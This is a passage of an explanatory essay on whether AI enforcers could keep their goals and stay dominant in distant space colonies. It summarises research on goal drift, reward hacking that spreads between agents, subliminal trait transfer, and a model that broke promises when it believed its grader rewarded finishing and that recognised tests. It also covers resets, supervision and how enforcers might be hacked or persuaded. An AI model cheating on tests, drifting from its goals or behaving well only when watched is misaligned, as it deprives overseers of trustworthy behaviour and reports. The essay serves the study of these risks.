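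Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with seven newer models, and none drifted over 30 simulated quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. Only GPT-4o-mini, also tested in the earlier study, still drifted. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models continue from a record in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 quarters. Several that had been steady on their own continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, both from OpenAI, consistently returned to the assigned goal.

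Some models recognised the correct goal but failed to pursue it fully. In another version, the agents had to cut emissions for a while and then return to maximising profit. Many spent new money on the right stocks but kept the old ones, despite instructions to use the whole budget. An enforcer might similarly notice that its predecessor had approved launches too freely and judge new requests strictly, yet leave the earlier approvals in force.

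These agents worked through a few simulated years in hours at most. The results can't be used to estimate a drift rate over a million years, and the models tested are already out of date. But the results do show that two undamaged copies can behave differently because they have read different histories, and that passing one test for drift doesn't predict passing the next. Menon and colleagues found that even a model's willingness to put its main instructions above a user's conflicting request was a poor guide to whether it would drift.

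### Habits that spread

Replicas in a colony would constantly read one another's decisions, so a bad habit in one could spread to the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, including a faulty one that correct code would always fail. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. The main experiments all used the same OpenAI model with fixed parameters.

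| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always marked as rejected | 34% |

Even a sentence about the checking process could lead agents to cheat. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that hadn't read it. The sentence didn't permit cheating, but the agents seem to have treated it as a description of what would be tolerated. Enforcers would know a great deal about how others audit them and might come to treat passing the audit as the real rule.

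Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated on purpose. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three more rounds, 30% of agents were cheating if the honest ones stayed silent, but 12% if they posted warnings. The cheating did not carry over when the networks moved on to a different problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

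Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one marked as accepted. This is encouraging, but it's compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5%. Engineers would need around three billion trials without a failure to be 95% sure that the rate was below one in a billion. They could run that many on copies of an enforcer, but the trials would only cover situations that somebody had thought of. Vaid also notes that Hu and colleagues, using another set-up, found that an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

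The agents that copied cheats could read them, but models can also pick up traits from material that seems unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. For example, a "teacher" model with a strong preference for cats can generate lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists can develop the same preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training on a teacher's output can also strengthen related preferences that the teacher wasn't given.

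Researchers first associated subliminal learning with models that share the same starting point, as replicas do. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that traits also passed between models that began with different random parameters, and in both directions between a model with 160 million parameters and one with 410 million. However, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect appeared when researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers, but disappeared when they retrained all of a model's parameters. The effect was strongest when that set was of moderate size. It also depended on minor details, such as whether the model received a standard opening instruction.

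Subliminal learning is probably a smaller danger to enforcers than ordinary imitation, because it only happens when a model trains on another model's output. An enforcer whose parameters never change can't acquire traits that way. If enforcers retrained themselves on their shared records, though, reading the records beforehand might not reveal which traits the training would pass on.

### Resetting, and what survives it

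The most direct remedy in *AGI and Lock-in* is to regularly reset AI systems to a state that their makers tested and approved. Suppose an enforcer has a one-in-a-million chance of drifting on any day. Without resets, it would drift after about 2,700 years on average. Resetting it every night would undo any drift by morning.

But a freshly reset enforcer has to learn from its predecessor's records who lives in the colony, which cases are pending and what last year's conspirators were planning, and those records may pass on the drift. If the records pass on one drift in five, the average time before a lasting drift rises only to about 14,000 years. To keep lasting drifts below an average of one per million years, the records would have to pass on fewer than one drift in 365.

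Vaid's experiments give some idea of how well resetting works. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of the time for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. But about a third of the agents cheated without having seen any cheat, and resetting would not have removed that tendency.

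In Menon and colleagues' experiment, the new model inherited the complete record of the old one's behaviour, and the drift often continued. The experiments used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a sensible precaution would be for an enforcer to inherit evidence, such as scans of probes and measurements of factories, but not its predecessor's rulings and reasons. It would then have to judge many cases again, and might contradict promises that colonists had relied on.

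Formation Research proposes restarts for the opposite purpose, to weaken a digital ruler's hold on power. A restarted ruler would no longer be adapted to the world around it, and others could use that chance to remove it. This is a problem for an enforcer, which has to stay dominant. A conspirator who knew the reset schedule would act just after a reset. Resetting the replicas one at a time would help, although the experienced ones would then have to brief the one that was just reset.

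### Supervisors that know less

Some jobs take too much learning to start again every day. For these, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests supervision by copies that have learned less. In its example, an AI researcher spends a long time on a difficult subject, and copies that spend much less time on it have to approve each insight or design. The supervisors haven't read whatever might have changed the researcher's mind, so they can judge its conclusions by the original standards.

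Drift and sensible learning can look alike from outside, so the supervisors need ways to tell them apart. They can compare the researcher's wishes with any part of the code that all reasonable readers would interpret the same way. They can also ask for an honest summary of the researcher's reasoning. If a less-informed copy that heard the summary would be certain that the researcher had abandoned a rule that was never to be broken, the institution should suspect drift. Another warning sign is disagreement between fresh copies that heard the same arguments in a different order.

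Less-informed supervisors can also reject good conclusions. If asked in 1900 to seize a few kilograms of uranium because someone might destroy a city with it, a physicist would probably have refused. To judge the request, the physicist would have had to learn nuclear physics, and would then no longer have been less informed. The enforcer faces this problem most with new dangers, where a mistaken refusal would do the most harm.

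Supervisors also have to keep rejected work from influencing other agents. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the rejected work cheated anyway. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected work from the shared record would stop the spread. Colonies would have to weigh deletion against the value of a complete record, since later investigators may need to know what a replica tried to do.

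An institution must also choose what the supervisors check for. Each supervisor could compare the others' goals with its own understanding of the code. Or one central interpreter could decide what the code means, and supervisors would check only that the others correctly predict its answers and want to follow them. Finnveden and colleagues think the central arrangement suits complicated goals better, because a system that doesn't understand a case will ask instead of guessing. But a central interpreter is a single point of failure, and a colony can't wait a century for its reply. Each colony would need its own interpreter, and their interpretations could diverge over time.

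### Testing a mind that may know it is a test

*AGI and Lock-in* also proposes retesting systems as they learn, with more tests of rare crises than of everyday business. These tests could fail because a disloyal system may behave well whenever it expects to be checked. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured a related tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. The run included no safety training and used reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's outputs and training strengthens whatever scored well.

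A model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever scores well behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of each version. They trained one copy on invented documents claiming that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents claiming the reverse. Each copy then faced a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

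| Version of the model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

More training had therefore made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed about its grader. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests, although its strength varied. This change in goals happened during training, before anyone had used the system, but enforcers that retrain themselves after they arrive could change in a similar way. An enforcer that behaved well to please a grader might pass every test on Earth, but nobody knows what it would pursue fifty light-years away, where its original graders could no longer reward or correct it.

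Højmark and colleagues found the problem by changing what the model believed. Finnveden and colleagues hope that inspectors will one day be able to do that directly, for example by making a system truly believe that nobody is testing it. Supervisors might also be able to read a system's internal computations and see that its goals had changed, without being exposed to the argument that changed them. Present methods are much cruder, and Højmark and colleagues also found cases where models recognised a test of this sort as a trap and gave the answer they thought the testers wanted.

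*AGI and Lock-in* expects future AI systems to do much of the work of understanding neural networks. According to the paper, a smarter system may also be harder to understand, but an institution willing to devote a lot of resources to understandable designs would probably get them. However, an understandable enforcer may be slower or less capable than one that nobody can inspect, and a colony may contain rivals who don't accept the same handicap.

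### The welfare of reset minds

If the enforcers have experiences that matter morally, these remedies could harm them. *AGI and Lock-in* raises, but doesn't answer, whether an institution run this way would be a moral catastrophe. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky imagines an extreme version, a virtual world whose digital inhabitants return to an earlier state whenever anything key changes. He finds this possibility scary by default.

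A colony that resets seven replicas every day would perform about 2.6 billion resets in a million years. How bad this would be depends partly on what a reset is. Each one might matter little if it is like forgetting yesterday, but if each day's replica is a separate individual, the colony ends seven lives every night. Resetting less often would end fewer lives, but each replica would lose more.

Testing replicas could be worse than resetting them. To learn how a replica behaves in a crisis, testers have to convince it that the crisis is real, perhaps thousands of times. If replicas can suffer and the shared code forbids extreme suffering, the code may require the enforcer to stop its own test programme.

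Finnveden and colleagues reply that minds very different from ours may be harmed by different things, and that designers might well be able to build AI systems for which this treatment is harmless. Such a design would also be safer, since a replica that doesn't mind being reset has no motive to avoid it. A critic could still object to creating a mind that is content with treatment nobody else would accept. A colony could archive a replica's memories instead of erasing them, which would take little space if it stored only the changes, but it would have to guard an archive of minds it had judged disloyal.

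Asking the replica wouldn't settle any of this, because its makers would have trained it to give certain answers, and it might give the same ones whether or not it could suffer. The designers would have to decide under uncertainty, and any mistake would be repeated in every colony.

### Avoiding dangerous questions

A very cautious institution could try to prevent drift by not learning things that cause it. *AGI and Lock-in* describes simple AI systems that recognise troublesome arguments and keep them away from more capable systems. The institution could also stop investigating philosophical ideas or unnecessary technologies. In the most extreme case, it would halt all progress, which would leave little to cause drift.

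The case for limiting inquiry is stronger for an enforcer than for a whole civilisation. An enforcer with a short list of rules doesn't need a complete theory of ethics to check whether a probe carries a copy of itself. If people had discovered most of the important physics before the first launch, the enforcer would rarely have to learn more. The colonists could still think about whatever they liked, as long as the enforcer didn't have to take part.

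Restricting what an enforcer thinks about works less well for the rules that would matter most. An enforcer that avoids new physics can't recognise a new way to destroy the universe, and one that avoids philosophy would have trouble deciding whether a new kind of mind can suffer. If it tried to protect itself by stopping the colonists' research too, it would no longer be a limited enforcer. A ban on technological progress could also leave a civilisation unable to escape its dying star.

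Refusing to reflect would also preserve mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues note that an incoherent set of values could survive indefinitely in an institution that prevented philosophical progress. They also consider the possibility that all institutions that reflect deeply would converge on similar behaviour, whatever values they started with. If so, only institutions that refused to reflect could keep very different values, and Finnveden and colleagues hope that such refusals would be uncommon.

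One of Menon and colleagues' experiments shows how hard it can be to separate drift from moral improvement. They told agents running a simulated emergency room to give priority to insured patients. Patient deaths and messages from hospital administrators then put pressure on the agents to treat the sickest first. Menon and colleagues scored any agent that did so as having drifted. That was the right way to measure obedience to the instruction, but most people would want a doctor to treat the sickest first. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that its remedies would suppress this kind of change too, because they work equally well against bad influences and good reasons.

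### How much alignment would be enough?

Preventing drift only helps if the enforcer had the right goals to begin with. Alignment, making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intended, is still unsolved. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a lasting institution needs only a relatively easy version of it, for three reasons. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to align a superintelligence. A dominant institution could ban rival systems, so its own AI could be slow and expensive. And the AI's goals would only have to be close to what people intended. For example, it could decide some borderline cases differently than its makers would, as long as it stopped every flagrant use of weapons of mass destruction and rarely interfered with ordinary life.

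The last of these fits built-in enforcers best, because a code with a few clear prohibitions can tolerate small errors of interpretation. The others are doubtful. Forethought wants the enforcer to be a superintelligence, which would be harder to inspect because humans would be less capable than the system they were inspecting. A chain of AI systems, each slightly stronger than the last, might help. An enforcer also might not be able to remain slow, since it might have to upgrade itself to match rivals built in the colony, and each upgrade would be another chance for its goals to change.

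People would also need time to solve even the easy version, and they would probably want AI systems to do much of the research. Some of that research is difficult to check. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experienced researchers had already judged. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Almost all the other models scored too close to chance to rule out luck, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

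With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. The test does suggest that their skill in choosing research has not kept up with their other abilities. The human researchers had an advantage because they could discuss their disagreements before settling on a judgement. A reader commenting on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Research on whether an enforcer will still be loyal in a million years would be especially hard to judge, since nobody could wait to see the result.

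Finnveden and colleagues consider their claims about storing information and defending a dominant institution solid, but they are somewhat less certain about creating AI systems with lasting goals. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't show that they have identified every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident that an institution could stay stable if it remained on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing.

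Enforcers couldn't rely on that option, since they would have to keep up with colonies that keep growing and inventing things. The estimate also concerns whether one well-resourced institution could keep its goals, while a shared code for a galaxy needs billions of separate enforcers to keep theirs. Even if people discovered how to prevent drift, every colony would have to keep applying the method, and nobody outside could correct a lapse in time.

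## Can an enforcer stay the strongest power in a growing colony?

An enforcer whose goals never change still needs enough force to act on them, and the amount it needs rises as the colony grows. Forethought calls for the enforcer to keep a decisive lead for as long as the colony lasts, but says little about how it would do so beyond monitoring industry and new AI systems.

### From one probe to a whole star

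Suppose a probe carries a factory that can build copies of itself and runs on one megawatt, about as much power as 800 American homes use. A star like the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, so the colony can double its power about 68 times before it uses everything the star emits. That takes 68 years if it doubles every year, and less than six if it doubles every month. At the pace of today's world economy, which doubles roughly every 25 years, it would take about 1,700 years.

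On the first day, the enforcer runs the colony's only factory, computers and launch site. The colonists, whether they travelled as passengers or as stored data, own nothing until the enforcer gives them something.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would dominate everyone else economically. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of the world's output could claim more than 90% of those resources. Unless a lead in output wins a disproportionate share, a country could use space to lock in a lead but not to gain one. An enforcer that lands first in an empty system already has a lead and only needs to lock it in. For example, it could reserve the orbits closest to the star for its own solar collectors, which would let it shade a rebel's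 collectors farther out. It could also black out the whole colony, so the colonists might reasonably object.

### How a lead disappears

Suppose the free part of the economy doubles every year and the enforcer's part every 1.01 years. An enforcer would fall behind at about this rate if it spent 1% of what it could reinvest on scanners and weapons. After *t* years its lead has shrunk by a factor of

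2<sup>*t*</sup> / 2<sup>*t*/1.01</sup> ≈ 2<sup>*t*/101</sup>.

The lead halves every 101 years, so a thousandfold lead is gone after about 1,000 years.

No colony can actually grow like this for 1,000 years, since it would become 10<sup>301</sup> times larger, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Growth stops after about 68 doublings, when the colony uses the whole star. A 1% handicap is therefore fairly harmless during the boom, but a larger one isn't:

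| Enforcer's doubling time, if the free economy doubles every year | Years until a thousandfold lead would be gone | Lead after 68 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 years | 1,007 | 630 to 1 |
| 1.05 years | 209 | 106 to 1 |
| 1.1 years | 110 | 14 to 1 |
| 1.2 years | 60 | none: the colonists are 2.6 times stronger |

The risk that colonists will overtake the enforcer returns after the boom, because the enforcer then has to last much longer. If colonists keep finding slightly better uses for their share of the starlight, and this shrinks the enforcer's lead by one part in 100,000 each year, a thousandfold lead lasts about 690,000 years.

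Growth could also be superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. The larger of two separate economies would then grow faster because it is larger, so its lead would widen. That would help an enforcer that started out ahead, but if it became the smaller party, it would fall behind faster and faster.

### Taking a fixed share of growth

The enforcer can avoid this race by taking a fixed share of everything the colony adds. Let *s* be that share, *K*<sub>0</sub> the size of the economy when the enforcer starts handing things over, and *K* its size later. The enforcer then holds

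*s* + (1 − *s*) × *K*<sub>0</sub>/*K*

of the whole. With a 5% share, it holds 14.5% after the economy has grown tenfold and 5.1% after it has grown a thousandfold, and it never falls below 5%. How fast the colonists grow no longer matters, as long as the enforcer can see all the growth.

Five per cent doesn't sound like dominance, but colonists who want to beat the enforcer have to make weapons first. Suppose the enforcer has always spent its share on weapons, and a group with a share *x* of the colony's output secretly turns all its factories to the same purpose. If both sides' weapons are equally good and never wear out, the group catches up after

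log<sub>2</sub>(*x* / (*x* − *s*))

doublings of the economy. If *x* is no larger than *s*, the group never catches up. The table shows how long the enforcer has to notice in a colony that doubles every year. The last column shows how much later the colony would reach the limit of its star because the enforcer's share produces nothing.

| Enforcer's share | All other producers conspire | Producers of half the output conspire | Producers of a tenth conspire | Delay in reaching the star's limit |
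|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 days | 11 days | 8 weeks | 8 months |
| 5% | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 1 year | 3.6 years |
| 10% | 9 weeks | 17 weeks | never | 7.6 years |
| 20% | 22 weeks | 38 weeks | never | 17 years |

An enforcer can therefore manage with a small share if it spots rearmament within days, but not if it inspects factories only once a year. Most governments on Earth spend only a few per cent of national income on soldiers and police. They rarely worry about their citizens' car factories, because converting them to make tanks takes months and everyone would see it. An automated colony might convert its factories within hours.

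One per cent of a star's output is more than 20 million times the sunlight that falls on Earth, but colonists who gave it up would hardly miss it. The 3.6-year delay might bother them more if they want to reach the next star first, although their neighbours would lose the same time if their enforcers took the same share. A sensible enforcer might take a large share during the boom and a smaller one once growth has stopped and it has built up a stock of weapons.

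### What the enforcer has to watch

The model assumes that the enforcer knows what the colony is producing. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant institution needs to control defensive weapons as well as superweapons and unauthorised departures, and possibly the spread of certain ideas too. Defensive weapons are on the list because a group that nobody can attack is also a group on which nobody can enforce anything. Forethought adds that the enforcer must detect attempts to blind it. In a colony, this comes down to watching a handful of things:

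| Target | What would give it away | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Large industry | Waste heat. A plant that uses a gigawatt gives off about as much heat as a sunlit rock one kilometre wide. | Many small plants, or one plant buried in a large rock |
| Computing | Chip factories and electricity use | Programs that need fewer chips than the inspectors expect |
| New advanced AI | Long training runs, or a sudden run of inventions | Training split into pieces among ordinary jobs |
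| Weapons | Unusual materials, tests and stockpiles | Tools with peaceful uses, such as mining lasers |
| Departing ships | The energy of the launch | Small, slow ships |
| The enforcer's own sensors | Separate sensors that disagree | Sabotage that looks like wear |

Finnveden and colleagues expect the enforcer to miss some things but think it could still catch a serious attempt to overthrow it, because that would take many suspicious steps. If it has a 5% chance of noticing each step, a plot with three steps escapes notice 86% of the time, but one with 100 steps escapes only about 0.6% of the time. Building a rival industry takes far more than 100 steps. Nobody knows how many it would take to trigger vacuum decay, so the enforcer would probably have to watch individual laboratories to prevent that.

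### What the watching would cost

The enforcer could also watch everybody. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that if the enforcer's own machines supply its energy, parts and weapons, colonists can't hurt it by going on strike. The enforcer then only has to stop people who actively resist, and in the extreme case it could assign one AI system to watch each person all day.

Finnveden and colleagues estimated the cost of such a watcher in 2022. Renting eight A100s, Nvidia chips for AI work, cost about $10 an hour, and together they did 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, probably at least as many as a human brain. The same eight chips cost about $11 an hour at the October 2026 rates listed in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026).

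Newer chips provide the same computing for less money. About two and a half of Nvidia's H100s match eight A100s. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 an hour for completed rentals of one H100 and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones, so a watcher costs about $7 to $9 an hour. Finnveden and colleagues noted that computing had become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade, and even the slowest of those rates would have halved the price by now. The comparison is rough because the sellers and contracts differ, but the price has not fallen as fast as forecast.

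Software has made up some of the difference. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Data Insights* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

At $7 an hour, one watcher costs about $61,000 a year. Watching 8 billion people today would cost about $490 trillion a year, roughly four times what the world produces. There are also too few chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the world has the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, enough for about six million watchers. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grew that fast, it would be enough for 8 billion watchers in about eight years.

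In a colony, energy matters more than today's prices. Those 15 million H100s need over 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts each, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At that rate, one watcher needs 1.7 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle. Watching a billion colonists would take less than one part in 100 trillion of the star's output, even with 2026 chips. For colonists with human bodies, then, Finnveden and colleagues are right that constant surveillance would need few resources.

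Digital colonists would change this. If most colonists are minds running on computers, and each mind and each watcher needs about as much computing as a human brain, then one watcher per mind would use half of the colony's computing. An enforcer limited to 1% of the computers could assign only one watcher to every 99 minds. It would have to watch machines and materials instead of individuals, which Forethought hopes will be enough.

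### Cleverer machines

The most direct way to overtake the enforcer is to build a better AI. An AI system may not understand what a much more capable one is doing or what will follow from it, so Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution might have to stay at the cutting edge, perhaps by banning anything better. Forethought would let colonists build a new superintelligence if it shares the enforcer's aims or can't interfere with the enforcer. But a less capable system is bad at checking the aims of a more capable one, so in practice the enforcer would probably have to limit what the new system could reach.

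Technological leads on Earth are currently short. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best AI models anyone can download were six to seven months behind the best private ones in hacking ability. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everybody else, unless the others attacked it or cut off its trade. Colonists with a secret, stronger AI would be in that nation's position. The enforcer is well placed to attack them or cut off their power, but it has to find out about the AI within months.

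Limiting access to computers would make it harder to build a dangerous AI, since training a powerful one takes a great many chips. But the limit would have to keep tightening, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. If the computing needed for a dangerous system halves every year, a limit of a million chips would have to fall to about one chip after 20 years, which would restrict even household appliances.

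Alternatively, the enforcer can keep improving itself. With 5% of the colony's computers, it can't out-research the other 95% unless its audits let it read their results and add its own. Every upgrade also risks changing its goals. It could reduce that risk by building and testing a better version of itself but leaving it switched off until the colonists nearly match the current version. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each version only slightly more capable than its testers, adding more testers, and giving them extra processing power to check its decisions.

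An enforcer that doesn't improve can stay the strongest power only by stopping everyone else from improving. A colony could live comfortably under such a ban, but it would be defenceless against a stronger civilisation that had no ban. The problem would disappear if people waited to send probes until they had built the best AI that physics allows. This is a good reason for the delay that Forethought suggests, although nobody knows how to tell when AI has reached that limit.

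### Breaking in and talking it round

Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about cybersecurity than about any other threat they list to a dominant institution. A single hack might do worldwide damage if one institution holds all the power, but not if power is spread out. The fixed share of growth does not protect the enforcer from hacking, because an attacker who takes control of its software also gets its factories and weapons. The more dominant the enforcer is, the more a successful attacker gains.

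If colonists have a one-in-a-million chance of breaking into the enforcer each year, they have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a million years. Formally verified software would be much harder to attack, but the proof wouldn't cover faulty chips or corrupt repair crews. A fix sent from Earth for a newly discovered flaw would also arrive years too late. One LessWrong commenter expects that whoever is further ahead in AI will be much harder to hack. If so, the enforcer's security, like the rest of its power, depends on staying ahead of the colonists in AI.

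Colonists could also try to persuade the enforcer. *AGI and Lock-in* includes the spread of ideas in its list of things to control for this reason. Governments suppress ideas because they depend on supporters who might change their minds. An institution whose AI systems are reliably loyal wouldn't need to, since no idea that spread among the rest of the population could threaten it. It would still need to if its AI systems stayed loyal only as long as they never encountered certain arguments, but Finnveden and colleagues think this is unlikely.

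A designer could lower the risk by dividing the work. One group of copies would talk to colonists and hear their complaints but control no weapons, while another would control the weapons and see only measurements and verdicts. Colonists who wanted to manipulate the enforcer would then have to persuade the first group or fake the measurements sent to the second. But an enforcer that colonists can't persuade also won't correct a mistake when they point it out, so they would need an authorised way to change the rules. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could prevent every revolution and still let people change the system by voting.

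### Ships that slip away

A ship that can leave doesn't have to defeat the enforcer. How hard it is to stop a ship from leaving depends mainly on its speed. This table is for a one-tonne ship flying to a star 4.2 light-years away. The energy figures are minimums, and a real engine would use more.

| Ship's speed | Energy at launch | Flight time | Time for a pursuer at 99% of light speed to catch it, if it leaves a year later |
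|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/s, three times Voyager 1's speed | What 33 American homes use in a year | 25,000 years | 1.5 hours |
| 1% of light speed | A one-megaton bomb | 420 years | 4 days |
| 10% of light speed | 108 such bombs | 42 years | 6 weeks |
| 90% of light speed | 28,000 such bombs | 4.7 years | 10 years |

Slow ships are easy to hide but also easy to catch. A fast ship would be hard to hide, because its launch would be one of the brightest events in the colony's history, but a pursuer would have to leave within five months to catch it before it arrived. The pursuer would also need nearly as much energy per tonne as humanity now uses in a year. The enforcer should therefore control any machine that could supply that much energy to a ship, but it can be less strict about small rockets. The greatest threat to it is a very light ship that can rebuild a whole industry on arrival, because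 a one-kilogram ship needs only a thousandth of the energy in the table.

Leaving also becomes less useful as settlement spreads. Finnveden and colleagues note that unauthorised travel probably wouldn't threaten an institution that had already sent out its own wave of colonists and controlled everything within reach. If the next star has an enforcer too, news of the launch arrives about five and a half months before a ship travelling at 90% of light speed, and 38 years before one travelling at 10%.

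Escape is mainly a problem for colonies at the edge. If colonies are evenly spaced through a ball of space, about 14% of them lie within five light-years of the edge when the radius is 100 light-years, and 3% when it is 500. The colonies at the edge are also the newest, so they would need the strictest launch control when their enforcers have had the least time to build sensors.

### Arriving second

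Forethought's rule that the enforcer must be in place before the first capable probe leaves follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose an ungoverned colony starts from one probe and doubles in size every year. An enforcer that lands ten years later would need to bring about 1,000 identical probes to match it. It would need about a million after 20 years and a billion after 30. If the colony doubles every month, an enforcer that lands one year later would need 4,096.

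An enforcer that leaves later can still succeed if it lands first. A ship travelling at 10% of light speed takes 100 years to reach a star ten light-years away. An enforcer travelling at 90% takes 11, so it could leave up to 88 years later and still arrive first. This makes the slow probes that people are likely to launch first much less worrying. But it would rarely work against a ship that already travels at 90% of light speed, because even a pursuer at 99% gains on it slowly.

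An enforcer that arrives after an ungoverned colony has grown would probably have to be invited in. Some colonies might agree so that they could trade with partners who trust the enforcer, but the colonies that most need one would be the least likely to agree.

### Governors and garrisons

Empires also tried to keep a loyal power in places too far away to command. Spanish officials in the Americas could set aside a royal order that didn't suit local conditions by declaring "I obey but do not comply." This discretion was useful, but it also let the people they had to live with influence the law.

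Colonists could also influence a governor through his pay. For decades the Massachusetts assembly voted its governor's salary a year at a time and refused to make it permanent. In 1767 the British Parliament passed the Townshend duties, partly to pay governors and judges directly so that they would no longer depend on the colonists. Giving an enforcer a fixed share of growth is the same remedy. The colonists understood the purpose of the duties, and the quarrel that followed helped bring on the American Revolution.

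Garrisons had the same weakness on a larger scale. In 1857 the East India Company's army in India had about 40,000 European and well over 200,000 Indian soldiers, and much of its Bengal army mutinied. The British won with reinforcements from overseas and the help of Indian troops who stayed loyal.

An enforcer avoids most of this. It needs no recruits, pay or food from the colony, it can build more of itself, and it has no relatives among the colonists. But unlike the British in 1857, it could not get reinforcements in time, so it has to win with what it has.

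The comparison also fails in a way that should worry the colonists. A governor who needed local support had to keep at least some local people content. A strike would do nothing to an enforcer that supplies itself, so the colonists would lose one of the few ways unarmed people can restrain a ruler. The enforcer's builders could deliberately restore some of this restraint. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that many redundant suppliers, unlikely to fail together, could provide some of an institution's essential services. If colonists ran those suppliers, a small faction couldn't disarm the enforcer, but a strike by nearly everyone would slowly weaken it. But nearly everyone in a colony might want to do what the shared code forbids, and the rest of the galaxy needs the enforcer most in such a colony.

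## How could the rules be changed when messages take years or millennia?

If nearly everyone in a colony wants to do something that the shared code forbids, they may be right. The builders may have banned something harmless, or missed a danger that somebody discovers centuries later. Forethought wants enforcers to accept updates, but warns that a code that is too hard to change could close off moral and social progress, while one that is too easy to change would let rogue actors rewrite it.

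### One amendment from start to finish

Suppose every colony lies within 100 light-years of Earth. In year 0, somebody on Earth proposes a new rule. Each colony votes as soon as it hears the proposal, and Earth announces the result once it has every vote.

| Colony's distance | Proposal arrives | Its vote reaches Earth | Result arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light-years | year 4 | year 8 | year 204 |
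| 50 light-years | year 50 | year 100 | year 250 |
| 100 light-years | year 100 | year 200 | year 300 |

Sending votes straight to the other colonies wouldn't help the outermost ones. Two of these on opposite sides of Earth are 200 light-years apart, so a vote cast in one in year 100 reaches the other in year 300, whether it is sent directly or through Earth. Earth could save time by stopping the count once it had a majority. If the colonies are evenly spaced, half of them are within 79 light-years, and if all of those voted yes, the count could end in year 159. The outer colonies would then have to follow a rule that passed without their votes.

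Forethought leaves open who should vote. One vote per colony would reward whoever founds colonies fastest, encouraging the race that the code is supposed to restrain, and one vote per person would reward whoever copies digital minds fastest. Fixing the list of voters on the day of the proposal would prevent both problems, but colonies founded during the 300 years could not vote.

Probes in flight also need the new rule. If an update leaves Earth ten years after a probe that travels at a fraction *v* of light speed, it catches the probe 10 × *v*/(1 − *v*) years after the update is sent. That is 90 years for a probe at 90% of light speed and 990 years for one at 99%. Most probes would land first. A probe that flies at 90% of light speed to a star 50 light-years away arrives 56 years after launch, and the update arrives four years later, so the colony spends its first four years under the old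 code.

Messages take much longer to reach a frontier that keeps moving away. Suppose its settlers are 100 light-years away when the proposal leaves, and advance at 90% of light speed on average. The proposal reaches the frontier after 1,000 years, and the votes take another 1,000 to come back. By then the frontier is 1,900 light-years away, and the result takes 19,000 years to catch up with it.

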